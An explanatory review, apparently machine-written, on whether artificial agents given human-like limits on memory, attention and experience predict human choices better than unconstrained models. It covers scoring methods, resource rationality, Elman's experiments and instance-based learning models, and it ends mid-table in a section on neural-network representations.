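# Do artificial agents with human-like limits on memory and representation predict human behaviour better?

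## What a human-like representation is and how predictions of behaviour are scored

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists build artificial agents to predict what people will do. An agent is a computational system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions by some internal rule to pursue a goal. Examples include a chess program and a ten-line model of a gambler choosing between slot machines. Engineers want agents that do a task well, but researchers who study behaviour use an agent as a hypothesis about what goes on in a person's head, as Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues explain in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026). These researchers judge the agent by how well it accounts for what people did, regardless of how well it does the task.

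Some designers give their agents a memory that fades, or cap how much they can store, because people have such limits. They hope the agents will then make mistakes where people do. Other designers add no such limits and train a large, flexible model on as much data as they can find. Researchers disagree about which approach predicts human behaviour better, partly because they compare different things and score them in different ways.

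### Representations and their limits

A representation is the internal code in which an agent stores what it has perceived or learned, and from which it acts. Someone who looks into the fridge and then goes to the shop acts on what they remember, perhaps that there was no milk, a few eggs and something green going off at the back. A shopping robot would need a representation too. Its software would reduce a camera image made of millions of numbers to a shorter list of numbers, and its arm would take things off the shelf based on that list. If the list included the exact number of eggs, the robot could buy exactly the right number, while the shopper, who remembers only "a few", would have to guess.

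A representation is cognitively plausible if its designers have deliberately given it a limit or structure for which there is evidence in people. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022), a survey of the field, describes a common goal of such work as a system with the same kinds of abilities and deficiencies as human cognition. A representational limit is any restriction on how much an agent can encode, keep or attend to. Researchers have mostly tried four kinds of limit.

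One feature of a human-like representation is compression. A shopper might remember "a few eggs" but not the number, the brand or the shelf. A designer can impose the same kind of loss on an agent by capping how many bits it stores, or how many bits its actions reveal about its situation (policy complexity).

People quickly lose information from working memory, the small, short-term store for what they are currently using, and misremember some of what remains. A shopper might forget the yoghurt by the time they reach the dairy aisle, or remember four eggs as five. To imitate this forgetting and noise, an agent's designer shrinks stored values slightly at every step or adds random error to them.

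People also attend to roughly one thing at a time. While the shopper reads the date on the milk, they don't notice the empty jar in the fridge door. Fuchs and colleagues give the example of a person in the path of an oncoming car, who has to judge its speed and saves time by ignoring a distant building, whose colour is irrelevant.

The remaining limit, experience, restricts what an agent can build its code from rather than the code itself. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a person must learn everything from well under a million hours of life. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths estimates would take one person more than 5,000 years to speak without a pause. Designers who want to match human experience cut the training text. Thamma and Heilbron (2025),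 in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, used 10 million words, about what a child takes in during the first two to five years, and then 100 million, roughly the intake by age 12.

An unconstrained model's representation is shaped only by its training objective and data, with no limit added to make it more human-like. "Unconstrained" is a relative term, because every such model still has a finite size, which may compress its representation in ways nobody planned.

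### Neural networks, language models and transformers

Most unconstrained models are neural networks. A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples to reduce the network's errors. The representation is the pattern of activity that the middle layers learn to produce through this training, rather than something a person writes by hand.

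A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. (The negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come is that word's surprisal, which researchers use to predict reading speed.) The transformer is the design behind most language models. For each word it computes a query, and for that word and every earlier one a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

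$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function produces the weights. The formula does not weaken words with distance, so a word 500 places back is as intact as the last one, provided it lies inside the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. Thamma and Heilbron call this perfect memory. To make it more like human memory, they multiplied the weights by a factor that gets smaller the further back a word is. The name "attention" is a little unfortunate, because the mechanism has access to everything in the window at once, while human attention leaves out most of a scene.

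### Three comparisons that look alike

The cleanest way to test the effect of a limit is to compare the same model with and without it. Thamma and Heilbron trained matched transformers with and without fading memory, giving them the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. They repeated this with up to ten different sets of starting weights. A consistent difference between the versions can therefore only come from the memory. Ablation, which means removing one component of a model and measuring what changes, follows the same logic. The result applies to the design tested and may not carry over to a larger network or another task. The comparison also doesn't show whether the limited model would outperform a good model of a different kind.

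Comparing two different kinds of model shows which one to use for forecasting, but seldom explains why it predicts better. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a small network with fading memory, called CORE, and found that it predicted people's choices better than a transformer with the same number and width of layers. But CORE also processed text as speech sounds, while the transformer processed it as word fragments. When Binz and Schulz switched CORE to word fragments, it lost about a tenth of its lead, so forgetting cannot explain the whole gap. The result of a comparison also depends on how strong the rival model is. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, ask modellers to put as much effort into fitting rival models as into fitting their favourite.

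Researchers can also tune a limit on the same behaviour it has to predict. Thamma and Heilbron describe a study by De Varda and Marelli, who added a bias towards recent words to a trained language model, GPT-2, and adjusted the bias's strength to best fit human reading times. Prediction improved, and the best strength was very small. But if the strength can go down to zero, the tuned model can never fit those data worse than the original did, so an improvement on them is weak evidence that people have the limit. The tuned strength is more informative, because researchers can compare it with measurements from memory experiments. If they instead fix the limit in advance from such measurements, it can make predictions worse, so an improvement is stronger evidence.

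One study can combine these designs. CORE's forgetting rates were fitted to human choices, so when Binz and Schulz removed forgetting, they ran a with-and-without test on a tuned limit. The test shows that this network predicts human choices better with some adjustable forgetting, but it doesn't establish whether the network forgets at the same speed as people.

### Held-out log-likelihood

A model that predicts choices gives each option a probability before the person chooses. To score it, researchers take the probability it gave to the option the person then picked, take the natural logarithm and add up the results over all choices:

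$$\text{LL}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(\text{choice}_t\mid \text{everything before choice } t)$$

A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the observed choices. These logarithms are negative or zero, and a total closer to zero is better. Suppose a person makes 100 choices, and one model gives each observed choice a probability of 0.6 while another gives each 0.5. The totals are 100 × ln 0.6 = −51.1 and 100 × ln 0.5 = −69.3, a gap of about 18.2. The full sequence of choices is therefore about 83 million times more probable under the first model, although the two models' probabilities for each choice differ by only 0.1.

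In a large data set, a small advantage per choice adds up to a large gap in total score. Removing forgetting from CORE worsened its score by 13,483 units, but Binz and Schulz summed that score over 597,873 choices, so the loss is about 0.023 per choice. This is equivalent to the typical (geometric mean) probability of the observed choice falling from about 0.645 to 0.630. The difference is modest, though with that much data it is unlikely to be due to chance.

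Held-out responses are used to score a model but not to fit it. They are necessary because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data. The word-fragment version of CORE did this, matching the training choices better than the original but the held-out choices worse. Researchers differ in what they hold out. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model on the choices of 90% of the participants in each of 160 experiments and scored it on the other 10%. Researchers usually fit a traditional cognitive model's settings to one person and then predict further choices by that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that testing traditional models on people they were not fitted to puts them at a disadvantage. Predicting choices in an experiment that was absent from training is harder still.

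If a model assigns zero probability to even one thing a person did, its total log score falls to minus infinity. This happened to one model that Hou (2026) tested on 24 classic psychological tasks in *S1CogBench*, because its software rounded probabilities to four decimals and 192 of 108,248 human answers came out at zero. Modellers guard against this with a noise term. Ostwald and colleagues let the button an agent presses differ from its internal decision with a small probability, so that an accidental press does not refute the theory.

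Many papers flip the sign and report the average per choice, so lower is better. Pure guessing scores ln 2 = 0.693 with two options and ln 4 = 1.386 with four. Hou tested models on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must discover a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. The open model that gave the most correct answers scored 1.552 at predicting people's choices, worse than guessing. The best predictor, at 1.344, was a language model fine-tuned on human choices. When Hou had every model pick its most probable option, the fine-tuned model also became the most accurate at the task. On another task, one model led in both accuracy and prediction. Skill at a task and skill at predicting people are therefore separate measurements, and the model that leads on one may not lead on the other.

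### The noise ceiling

How good a score is depends on how much of the outcome anyone could predict from the information given. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) observes that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting from a share's past returns whether it will rise, but a dismal failure in predicting the motion of the Earth. No model of human behaviour can be right every time, because different people answer the same question differently, and so does the same person on different occasions. The best score any model could reach is called the noise ceiling.

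Imagine 100 people facing the same gamble, of whom 70 take the safe option. A model with no information except the gamble can do no better than give "safe" a probability of 0.7, and its log-likelihood is then −61.1. Guessing gets −69.3. Only 8.2 units separate total ignorance from perfection, and a model that says 0.6 has already won 6.1 of them. Fudenberg and colleagues call this share a theory's completeness:

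$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

where E is the prediction error of a naive guess, of the model and of the best possible rule. By this measure a standard theory of choice under risk, cumulative prospect theory, was 95% complete at predicting how people value lotteries. The best model of how people produce random-looking sequences reached 24%.

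Researchers estimate the ceiling from the observed frequencies when each question has enough answers, as in the gamble. With fewer answers, they use some people's answers to predict other people's. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten participants judged the same pairs of sentences. Predicting each person's judgments from the majority vote of the other nine gave a lower bound on the ceiling, and including the person's own vote gave an upper bound. Such estimates can be wrong. For brain recordings, *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) reports that some estimators give ceilings that are too low because individuals differ in how they mix the signals they share. The ceiling also depends on the information used for prediction. A model given a person's earlier choices can distinguish cautious people from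 bold ones, so it can exceed a ceiling calculated from the gamble alone.

### Letting the model act

An absurd model of behaviour can still have a good log-likelihood. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until the odds reverse halfway through. People notice after a few trials and switch. A model that assumes only that people will probably repeat their last choice predicts well, because they usually do. If someone repeats on 90% of trials, the model's average log-likelihood is −0.33, against −0.69 for guessing. Its predictions follow the person's switch only because it is given their previous choices. When it plays by itself, rewards have no effect on its choices, so it doesn't learn to move to the better machine after the reversal.

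The remedy is simulation. Researchers run the model from the first trial, feed its own choices and their outcomes back into it, and check whether the result shows the effects that people show. When Namazova and colleagues did this with Centaur on the reversal task, some runs never switched machines at all. Centaur had predicted choices in that task better than the general language model underneath it, yet it reversed less clearly when it played alone. (The choices it had predicted came from a simple learning algorithm standing in for people, so this part of the evidence is indirect.)

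Simulations often fail to reproduce even the direction of a human effect. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published human findings. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed none or the reverse, and 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size. Binz and Schulz, who describe a good fit as necessary but not sufficient, tested CORE on 67 known effects. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the published direction, or if it was absent where the original study had predicted no effect. CORE reproduced 50, and the version without forgetting reproduced 42. Six of the misses were in the right direction but not statistically significant. Some of those effects are also unreliable in people. When Binz and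 Schulz redrew samples of the original size from the human data, the effects reappeared only 65 to 85% of the time.

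## The arguments for and against building in human limits

Adding a human limit to an agent takes effort and discards information the agent could have used. Researchers have several reasons for doing it anyway, and some could be right even if others are wrong. Someone could doubt that a poor memory helps an agent learn, for example, but still expect it to help the agent predict human behaviour.

### Mistakes that come from limits

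The most direct argument for building in human limits is that many human errors are side effects of limited memory, attention or time, and a model without those limits lacks the cause of those errors. If both claims are true, an unconstrained model will err in different places from people, or not at all, so a designer who wants to predict people should give the model their limits.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who has to pick one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the remaining five. Psychologists use the term "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough. A model that compares all seven gambles and picks the one with the highest average payout will often predict a different choice.

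The first premise is true of only some errors, though. Lieder and Griffiths trace several biases to limits, but they also cite explanations in which people approach an unusual laboratory task with strategies suited to everyday life, or pursue a goal the experimenter didn't intend. One of their examples is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If such an explanation is right, giving a model a worse memory won't make it show the bias.

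### Resource rationality

A list of known shortcuts is not enough to build a predictive model. Psychologists have proposed so many that it is often hard to tell which one a person will use in a new situation. Resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation, offers a way to work this out. A researcher who adopts it calculates behaviour from a limit instead of fitting the behaviour to observed choices. In simplified form, Lieder and Griffiths define the best shortcut, $h^{*}$, as

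$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]\Big)$$

where H is the set of shortcuts that a human brain can carry out and u is how good the result is for the person. The cost is what the person loses by spending time and mental effort on this decision rather than on later ones. The researcher starts by stating the problem the person has to solve, then lists the mental operations available and what each one costs. From these the researcher derives the best shortcut, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they disagree.

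Suppose exactly one of two slot machines pays out on each round, and 70% of the time it is the left one. Always betting on the left machine would win 70% of rounds, but people usually bet on each machine about as often as it pays. Now suppose a person can use their experience only by recalling past rounds, which takes one second per round, and then bets on the machine that paid in most of them. If they recall one round, they bet left 70% of the time and win 58% of their bets; recalling three raises these figures to 78% and 61%.

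If the rest of a round takes ten seconds, recalling one past round earns about 3.2 wins a minute and recalling three earns about 2.8. The best policy for this limited mind is therefore to recall one round and bet, which produces the 70% that people show without being fitted to their choices. The calculation also predicts that people will think for longer and bet left more often if the rest of a round takes a minute, because three recollections then earn more than one. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 derivation by Vul and colleagues that uses this logic to work out how many mental simulations a person should run before each decision.

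A computer can also search for the best shortcut. Fuchs and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths treated each step of thinking about a gamble as a move that carries a penalty, and added a move that ends the deliberation. Their algorithm rediscovered several known strategies, including take-the-best, in which a person looks only at the most probable outcome. It tended to use such shortcuts when one outcome was much likelier than the others or when little was at stake, and to make more thorough comparisons when the stakes were high. The choices of 200 online participants followed the same pattern.

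People don't always use their limits as well as the theory assumes. In one common task, they watch moving dots, judge whether more are going left or right, and earn points for speed and accuracy. Researchers have calculated how much evidence would earn the most points per second, and Lieder and Griffiths report that people collect more than that before answering. A model could therefore have the right limit and still predict badly because it assumes the person makes the best use of it. The method also lets researchers keep revising the assumed limits until the model matches people's behaviour, which makes the result a fit to the data rather than a prediction.

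### Scarce data and new situations

Researchers often have to predict behaviour from a few observations. *Learning and development in neural networks*, by Elman (1993), includes a puzzle that shows why this is hard. The strings 101101, 000000 and 001100 belong to one group, and 010110, 111011 and 000111 belong to another. Two rules fit these examples but put a new string, 011101, in different groups. If the first group contains only strings that read the same backwards, the new string belongs in the second. If the first group contains only strings with an even number of ones, the new string belongs there, because it has four.

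The examples don't determine the answer, so it depends on the assumptions the learner starts with. A learner that already knew to look for symmetry would need very few examples, provided symmetry was the right rule. The argument from scarce data applies the same reasoning to models of people. Many models fit any small set of human choices. A flexible model needs more data to rule out the wrong ones, whereas a correct limit rules out many of them in advance. A model with a correct limit should therefore predict better when human data are scarce, but its lead should shrink as the data grow, because the extra data would rule out the same wrong models.

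A related argument is that building in human limits helps a model predict behaviour in situations for which there are no human data. People bring the same memory and attention to every task, but the patterns in their choices change with the payoffs, the instructions and the screen layout. A model that has learned only those patterns may therefore fail in a new task. A model with the right limit can still be useful, because a researcher can calculate what a mind with that limit would do there. Lieder and Griffiths therefore call finding the underlying mechanism critical to predicting behaviour in novel situations.

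This argument holds only if the limit is constant. Lieder and Griffiths treat people's constraints as fixed when they derive a strategy, but acknowledge that development and exhaustion can change them. If a person's effective memory span is four items in one task and seven in another, a limit measured in the first task will give wrong predictions in the second.

### "Less is more"

Limits might also help an agent learn. People who start learning a language in childhood end up better at it than people who start later, and in 1990 the linguist Newport considered whether this happens because adults' other mental abilities have grown. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, Newport's idea, known as the "less is more" hypothesis, was that adults have trouble with the finer points of grammar because they try to analyse too much information at once. The argument for limited agents is that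 a learner can go wrong in many ways on a complex subject, and a small memory hides the complex cases until the learner has mastered the simple ones, so a learner that starts with a small memory can end up knowing more.

Elman tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the next word in an artificial language, with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network's memory came from feeding its internal state back in at each word. With this memory intact from the start, the network failed to master even the sentences it trained on. It sometimes matched a verb to a distant subject but failed to match one to a nearby subject. Elman then wiped the fed-back state after every third or fourth word, lengthened the interval in stages to six or seven words, and finally stopped wiping it. Trained this way, the network learned the language and could also process new sentences.

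Elman's explanation is that the short window limited the network to simple sentences and fragments of longer ones. The network could learn from these to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and to recognise which verbs take an object. It could then use this knowledge to learn from longer sentences once it could process them.

Elman also warns that a restricted start can be disastrous. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the trainer holds back the case where both inputs are 1 until late in training, the network learns to output 1 whenever either input is 1, and it typically can't correct this afterwards.

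Other researchers had trouble repeating the language result. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained similar networks on six versions of a similar language. They ran each version 20 times with the full language from the start and 20 times with simple sentences first. Starting simple did not do better in any of the six versions, and it did worse overall. On the version most like Elman's, the networks trained on the full language from the start reduced their average error from 2.6 to 0.024.

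In these runs, Rohde and Plaut varied the order of the sentences but not the size of the memory. Their networks still learned such a language with a full memory and without starting on simpler sentences, so neither restriction is necessary. Rohde and Plaut also used different training settings from Elman's, including initial connection strengths drawn from a range a thousand times wider, so Elman's first network may have failed because of its settings rather than its memory.

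Even if limits help agents learn, they need not help predict human behaviour. Elman's successful network had its full memory restored by the end of training, and Elman tested it on grammar, not on how well it predicted what people do. Thamma and Heilbron later found that fading memory helped transformers learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times.

### Working with people

An agent that shares a task with a person has to plan for what the person will do next, including their mistakes. If those mistakes come from human limits, the agent has to account for them. Fuchs and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to hand control back to its driver. Researchers have built cognitive models to predict how long the driver will take to respond, depending on what the driver is doing and how difficult it is. A car designed on the assumption that the driver is always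 watching the road would hand over control too late.

This is a good reason for the car to have an accurate model of the driver, but not for it to have a driver's eyesight or attention span, which would make it more dangerous. The argument also doesn't favour any particular way of building the model, because a flexible network trained on thousands of recorded handovers might predict the delay just as well.

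### What a flexible model can learn from enough data

The main argument against building in limits is that a flexible enough model can learn their effects from human data. A limit matters for prediction only through the patterns it leaves in behaviour, and with enough examples such a model can learn any regular pattern, so building in the limit adds nothing. Suppose people give almost no weight to a payout from ten rounds ago. A network that stores every payout perfectly can learn from their choices to do the same, and its predictions will then match those of a model that forgets old payouts.

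A flexible model also spares the designer from deciding which limits matter in each task. Centaur is a language model trained on choices from 160 experiments. The paper describing it, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), criticises most existing models for handling only one kind of problem. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people choose but not how they learn, plan or explore.

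This argument doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the amount may differ from task to task. A psychologist with a new experiment and forty participants has far less data than the Centaur team had. This argument and the argument from scarce data could therefore both be right, but for data sets of different sizes.

A second objection is that a wrong limit can be worse than none. If a limit prevents a model from representing something people actually do, more data won't help, whereas an unconstrained model can still learn the behaviour. In Elman's puzzle, if the true rule is whether a string has an even number of ones, a learner that can only sort by symmetry will keep misclassifying strings like 011101 however many examples it sees. Designers can reduce this risk by making the limit's strength adjustable, so that it can be fitted to zero. But fitting the strength requires human data,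 and the main reason for adding a limit was to need less data.

### Identical choices from different mechanisms

Even if a model with a built-in limit predicts people extremely well, the fit alone can't confirm that people have that limit, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same choices. According to Lieder and Griffiths, infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given behaviour.

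Ada and Ben are playing a slot machine that has paid 8, then 4, then 10. Ada is forgetful, and her memory of each payout loses half its weight every round. She estimates what the machine is worth by averaging what is left:

$$\frac{10+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 8}{1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}}=\frac{14}{1.75}=8$$

Ben remembers every payout perfectly, but he believes the machine changes over time, so he deliberately gives each payout half the weight of the one after it. His estimate is also 8. If a second machine always pays 7.5, Ada and Ben both stay with the first one, and their estimates will stay equal no matter what it pays next. Models of Ada and Ben would get the same log-likelihood on any amount of held-out data from this game.

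The two models predict the same choices in this game, but their predictions can differ when the situation changes. Suppose a technician tells both players that the machine has never changed. Ben then weights the three payouts equally, gets an average of 7.33 and moves to the second machine. Ada can't recover what she has forgotten, so her estimate is still 8 and she stays. A researcher could also tell the players apart by asking what the machine paid two rounds ago.

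### The cost to performance

People usually want an agent to do its task well, and a limit can make it perform worse. An agent with more capacity can do everything a more limited one can, so the limited agent's best possible result is never higher and is often lower. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a trade-off between reward and the number of bits an agent can learn about its surroundings.

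An agent doesn't always reach the best result available to it, however. Arumugam and colleagues point out that when there are too many options to explore in the time available, searching for the best one may be a poor use of that time, and the agent can aim for something simpler that it can find. Building in limits also does less harm if the designer keeps two systems, as in the car example, with a limited model to predict the person and an unconstrained one to drive.

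### The claim in the 2022 survey

Fuchs and colleagues state in their survey that, in published studies, cognitively plausible representations have come closest to the way people think, and have probably fitted it best as well. A reader could easily take this to mean that limited models had predicted behaviour better than unconstrained ones when the two were compared.

The survey cites only one study for the claim, by Stocco and colleagues (2021), and that study tested something else, the Common Model of Cognition. This is a general blueprint for a human-like mind with five parts: perception, action, working memory, long-term memory and procedural memory, which holds knowledge of how to do things. According to a follow-up paper, *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022), the team matched each part to a brain region and used the blueprint's connections to model how activity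 in one region affects activity in the others. They then checked the result against brain scans of people doing tasks that involved language, mathematics, decisions and other abilities. The Common Model fitted the scans better than several rival blueprints.

The rival models had the same five parts and differed only in how these were connected. All of them included a working memory, so none was unconstrained. The study also judged the models against brain activity, not against what the participants chose or did. Sibert and colleagues say that models built on blueprints of this kind often match human behaviour closely, but the 2021 study, as they describe it, did not test that. Its result is evidence about how parts of the brain work together, and it leaves open whether a limit improves the prediction of behaviour.

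### Results that would count for or against each argument

| Argument | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors come from limits | Adding a limit makes the model err on the same questions as people | The limited model makes more errors, but different ones from people |
| A correct limit replaces scarce data | The limited model leads when human data are few, and its lead shrinks as they grow | The unconstrained model predicts just as well from the same small data set |
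| A limit carries over to new situations | A limit set on one task improves predictions on another without any refitting | Each task needs a different strength of limit |
| Limits help learning | The same network learns more when its memory starts small, under a range of training settings | The advantage disappears once researchers tune the training of the full-memory network |
| Agents that work with people need to know their limits | Teams do better when the agent's model of its partner includes the limits | A partner model without built-in limits serves the team equally well |
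| A flexible model can learn the effects of limits | The limited model's lead falls to nothing as human data grow | A lead remains even with very large data sets |
| A wrong limit is worse than none | Predictions drop below the unconstrained model's when the limit differs from the human one | Even a badly set limit improves predictions |
| Good fit does not confirm a limit | A model without the limit predicts the same choices equally well | The models disagree in a new condition, and people do what only the limited model predicted |
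| Limits lower task performance | The agent scores worse at the task with the limit than without it | It scores as well or better with the limit |

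## Agents that decide from fading memories of past outcomes

Ada, the forgetful slot-machine player, values a machine by averaging the payouts she still remembers. Instance-based learning turns this idea into a general model of choice. It takes its account of forgetting from ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a theory of how people recall information and solve problems. An instance-based agent stores what happened each time it made a choice. When it chooses again, it gives the most weight to recent experiences and to those that resemble the present situation.

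### From a stored experience to an expected value

The agent stores each experience as an instance, a record of the situation, the choice and the outcome. *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes this store as the main difference from reinforcement learning models. A simple reinforcement learner keeps one running estimate of each action's value and discards the individual events.

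Every instance has an activation, a number that describes how easily it comes to mind:

$$A_i=\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}t_j^{-d}+MP\sum_k \text{Sim}(v_k,c_k)+\varepsilon_i$$

In the first term, $t_j$ is the time since the $j$th occurrence of experience $i$, and $d$ is the decay rate. Recent or frequent experiences have higher activation. The second term compares each feature of the stored situation, $v_k$, with the same feature of the current one, $c_k$. Similarity is zero for an exact match and negative otherwise, and the mismatch penalty MP sets how much a difference lowers activation. The last term is random noise, so the agent doesn't always recall the same things.

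Activations then determine the probability of retrieving each instance:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature, τ, controls how far the strongest memories dominate. At a low temperature, the most active instance gets nearly all the probability. Finally, the agent blends the retrieved outcomes, $u_i$, into an expected value for the option:

$$V=\sum_i P_i u_i$$

It does this for every option and picks the one with the highest value.

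Suppose an option paid 10 two steps ago and 0 eight steps ago. With a decay rate of 0.5, a temperature of 1 and no noise or mismatch term, the two memories have weights of $2^{-0.5}=0.71$ and $8^{-0.5}=0.35$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives retrieval probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33, so the agent expects 6.7. An agent that remembered both payouts perfectly and averaged them would expect 5. If a second option always paid 6, the forgetful agent would stay with the first option, while the agent with perfect memory would switch to the second.

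Ada's memories lose half their weight every round, so a payout from two rounds ago outweighs one from eight rounds ago by 64 to 1, and that ratio stays the same however long she waits. In ACT-R, however, forgetting slows as a memory ages. If the agent doesn't choose the option for 100 steps, the payouts are 102 and 108 steps old, their retrieval probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and the expected value has drifted down to 5.1, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the option.

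Modellers usually leave the decay rate at ACT-R's standard value of 0.5 instead of tuning it to the choices they want to predict, which makes a good match with those choices more informative. But how forgetful the agent is also depends on the temperature. Some instance-based models use a temperature of about 0.35, at which the agent in the example would expect 8.8 instead of 6.7.

### The cyber-attack game

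Fuchs and colleagues use a study by Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, to illustrate cognitively plausible representations. In the study's game, players act as an employee who steals data from the company's computers. For each of six computers, they see the reward for a successful attack, the penalty for getting caught and the probability that one of two security analysts is watching it. After picking a computer, they get a message, which may include a warning that an analyst is watching. They then either attack or withdraw for zero points. The game has four rounds of 25 trials, with new computers in each round.

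Some warnings are false. A warning always appears when an analyst is watching, and it appears on unwatched computers just often enough to make an attack after a warning worth nothing on average. For example, one computer had a reward of 5 and a penalty of 5, and an analyst watched it 36% of the time. The defence gave false warnings another 36% of the time, so half of all warnings were true. Game theorists assume that a perfectly rational player withdraws when attacking and withdrawing are worth the same, so this player would attack only when there was no warning, on about 33% of trials.

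*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that its 98 human players attacked far more often, on 79.4% of trials. Even after a warning, they attacked nearly three-quarters of the time.

The instance-based agent started with seven memories. Five came from a simulated practice round in which it attacked computers at random. The other two represented what players learn from the instructions. In one, an attack without a warning earned 10. In the other, an attack after a warning earned 5, a middle value because the attack could win or lose. The agent was not trained on human choices and learned only from its own wins and losses over the 100 trials. The researchers ran it 1,000 times, clearing its memory after each run.

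The agent also attacked on about 79% of trials. On a typical trial, the share of simulated players who attacked was within about 4 percentage points of the share of people who did. The correlation between these shares across trials was 0.72, but only 0.32 in the first round. The simulated players also varied much as people did, from those who usually obeyed the warnings to those who almost always attacked.

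This match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers revised the agent after seeing how people played. An earlier version that stored only actual outcomes attacked on about 49% of trials. The final version also stores what it expected before each decision. If it expects to win 4 and loses 6, it remembers both numbers, which average −1, so the loss deters it much less. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a source of confirmation bias. Both versions had fading memories, so forgetting alone left a gap of 30 percentage points, which storing expectations closed. The researchers didn't compare the agent with a version that remembered everything equally well, so the match doesn't show what forgetting contributed. They compared it with a perfectly rational player, which is a weak baseline because it differs from people in much more than memory.

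There is better evidence for a limit on attention. The warning message covered the chosen computer's details on the screen, so the researchers made the agent decide from the warning alone. An earlier version that also used the details attacked heavily watched computers less often than people did. In another condition, Cranford and colleagues told 96 players how often the warnings on each computer were false, and the players still attacked on 81% of trials. An agent that used this number attacked too rarely. Its typical error was 13 percentage points, compared with 4 for the agent without the number. People apparently ignored the number or didn't know what to do with it.

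The agent was less accurate at predicting which computer people would pick. In the last round, people preferred one with a reward of 6 and a penalty of 3, although an analyst watched it about half the time. The agent tended to choose computers that had moderate rewards and that analysts watched less often. Fuchs and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they describe the agent's preferences as equivalent to people's.

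The researchers also used the agent to predict individual players. After each trial, they replaced the agent's latest choice and outcome in memory with the player's, and corrected its stored expectation if it had predicted the wrong decision. The agent then predicted 86% to 91% of decisions correctly, depending on the round. But always predicting an attack would have been right about 79% of the time. Nearly half the players attacked on more than 95% of trials, so predicting each player's usual choice would have done better still. These simple alternatives make it hard to tell how much of the agent's accuracy came from its memory.

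### Combining the memory with a neural network

An instance-based agent needs a way to judge whether two situations are similar. In the cyber-attack game, the researchers could list the relevant features by hand, but this is harder with a photograph or an email. Malloy and Gonzalez (2024), in *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making*, instead used representations from generative neural networks, which learn to produce images or text.

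Malloy and Gonzalez made two additions to the basic agent. The first replaced or supplemented the hand-listed features with the network's internal code, so the agent retrieved memories of images or emails with similar codes. The second was a network that learned to predict value directly from the code. It was trained on the basic agent's value estimates, so it learned to imitate an agent whose memories fade. They tested the basic agent, the agent with each addition, and a full version that weighted the two kinds of prediction equally. All four used the standard decay rate of 0.5, and none had memory settings fitted to the participants.

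In the first experiment, 25 people repeatedly chose between three patterns that differed in shape, colour and texture. One of the nine features, such as red, was the target. Choosing the pattern with that feature earned a point 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others earned a point 25% of the time. The target changed after 20 to 25 trials. In the second experiment, 154 people first learned which shape was rewarded, then chose between shapes that also had colours, and then between shapes with both colours and textures. In the third, 224 people judged whether emails were phishing, which tries to trick the reader into giving away passwords or money. An OpenAI language model produced the network code for each email, a list of 1,536 numbers.

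Malloy and Gonzalez measured fit by the squared difference between the model's performance and each participant's. They plotted the results in charts, which show the following pattern:

| Experiment | Basic agent | Memory with network codes | Network that predicts values | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the feature that pays | Poor fit, learned too slowly | Poor fit, learned too slowly | Nearly as good as the full version | Best fit |
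| Transfer from shape to colour and texture | Worst fit by a wide margin | In between, better on the later tasks | In between, better on the first task | Best fit |
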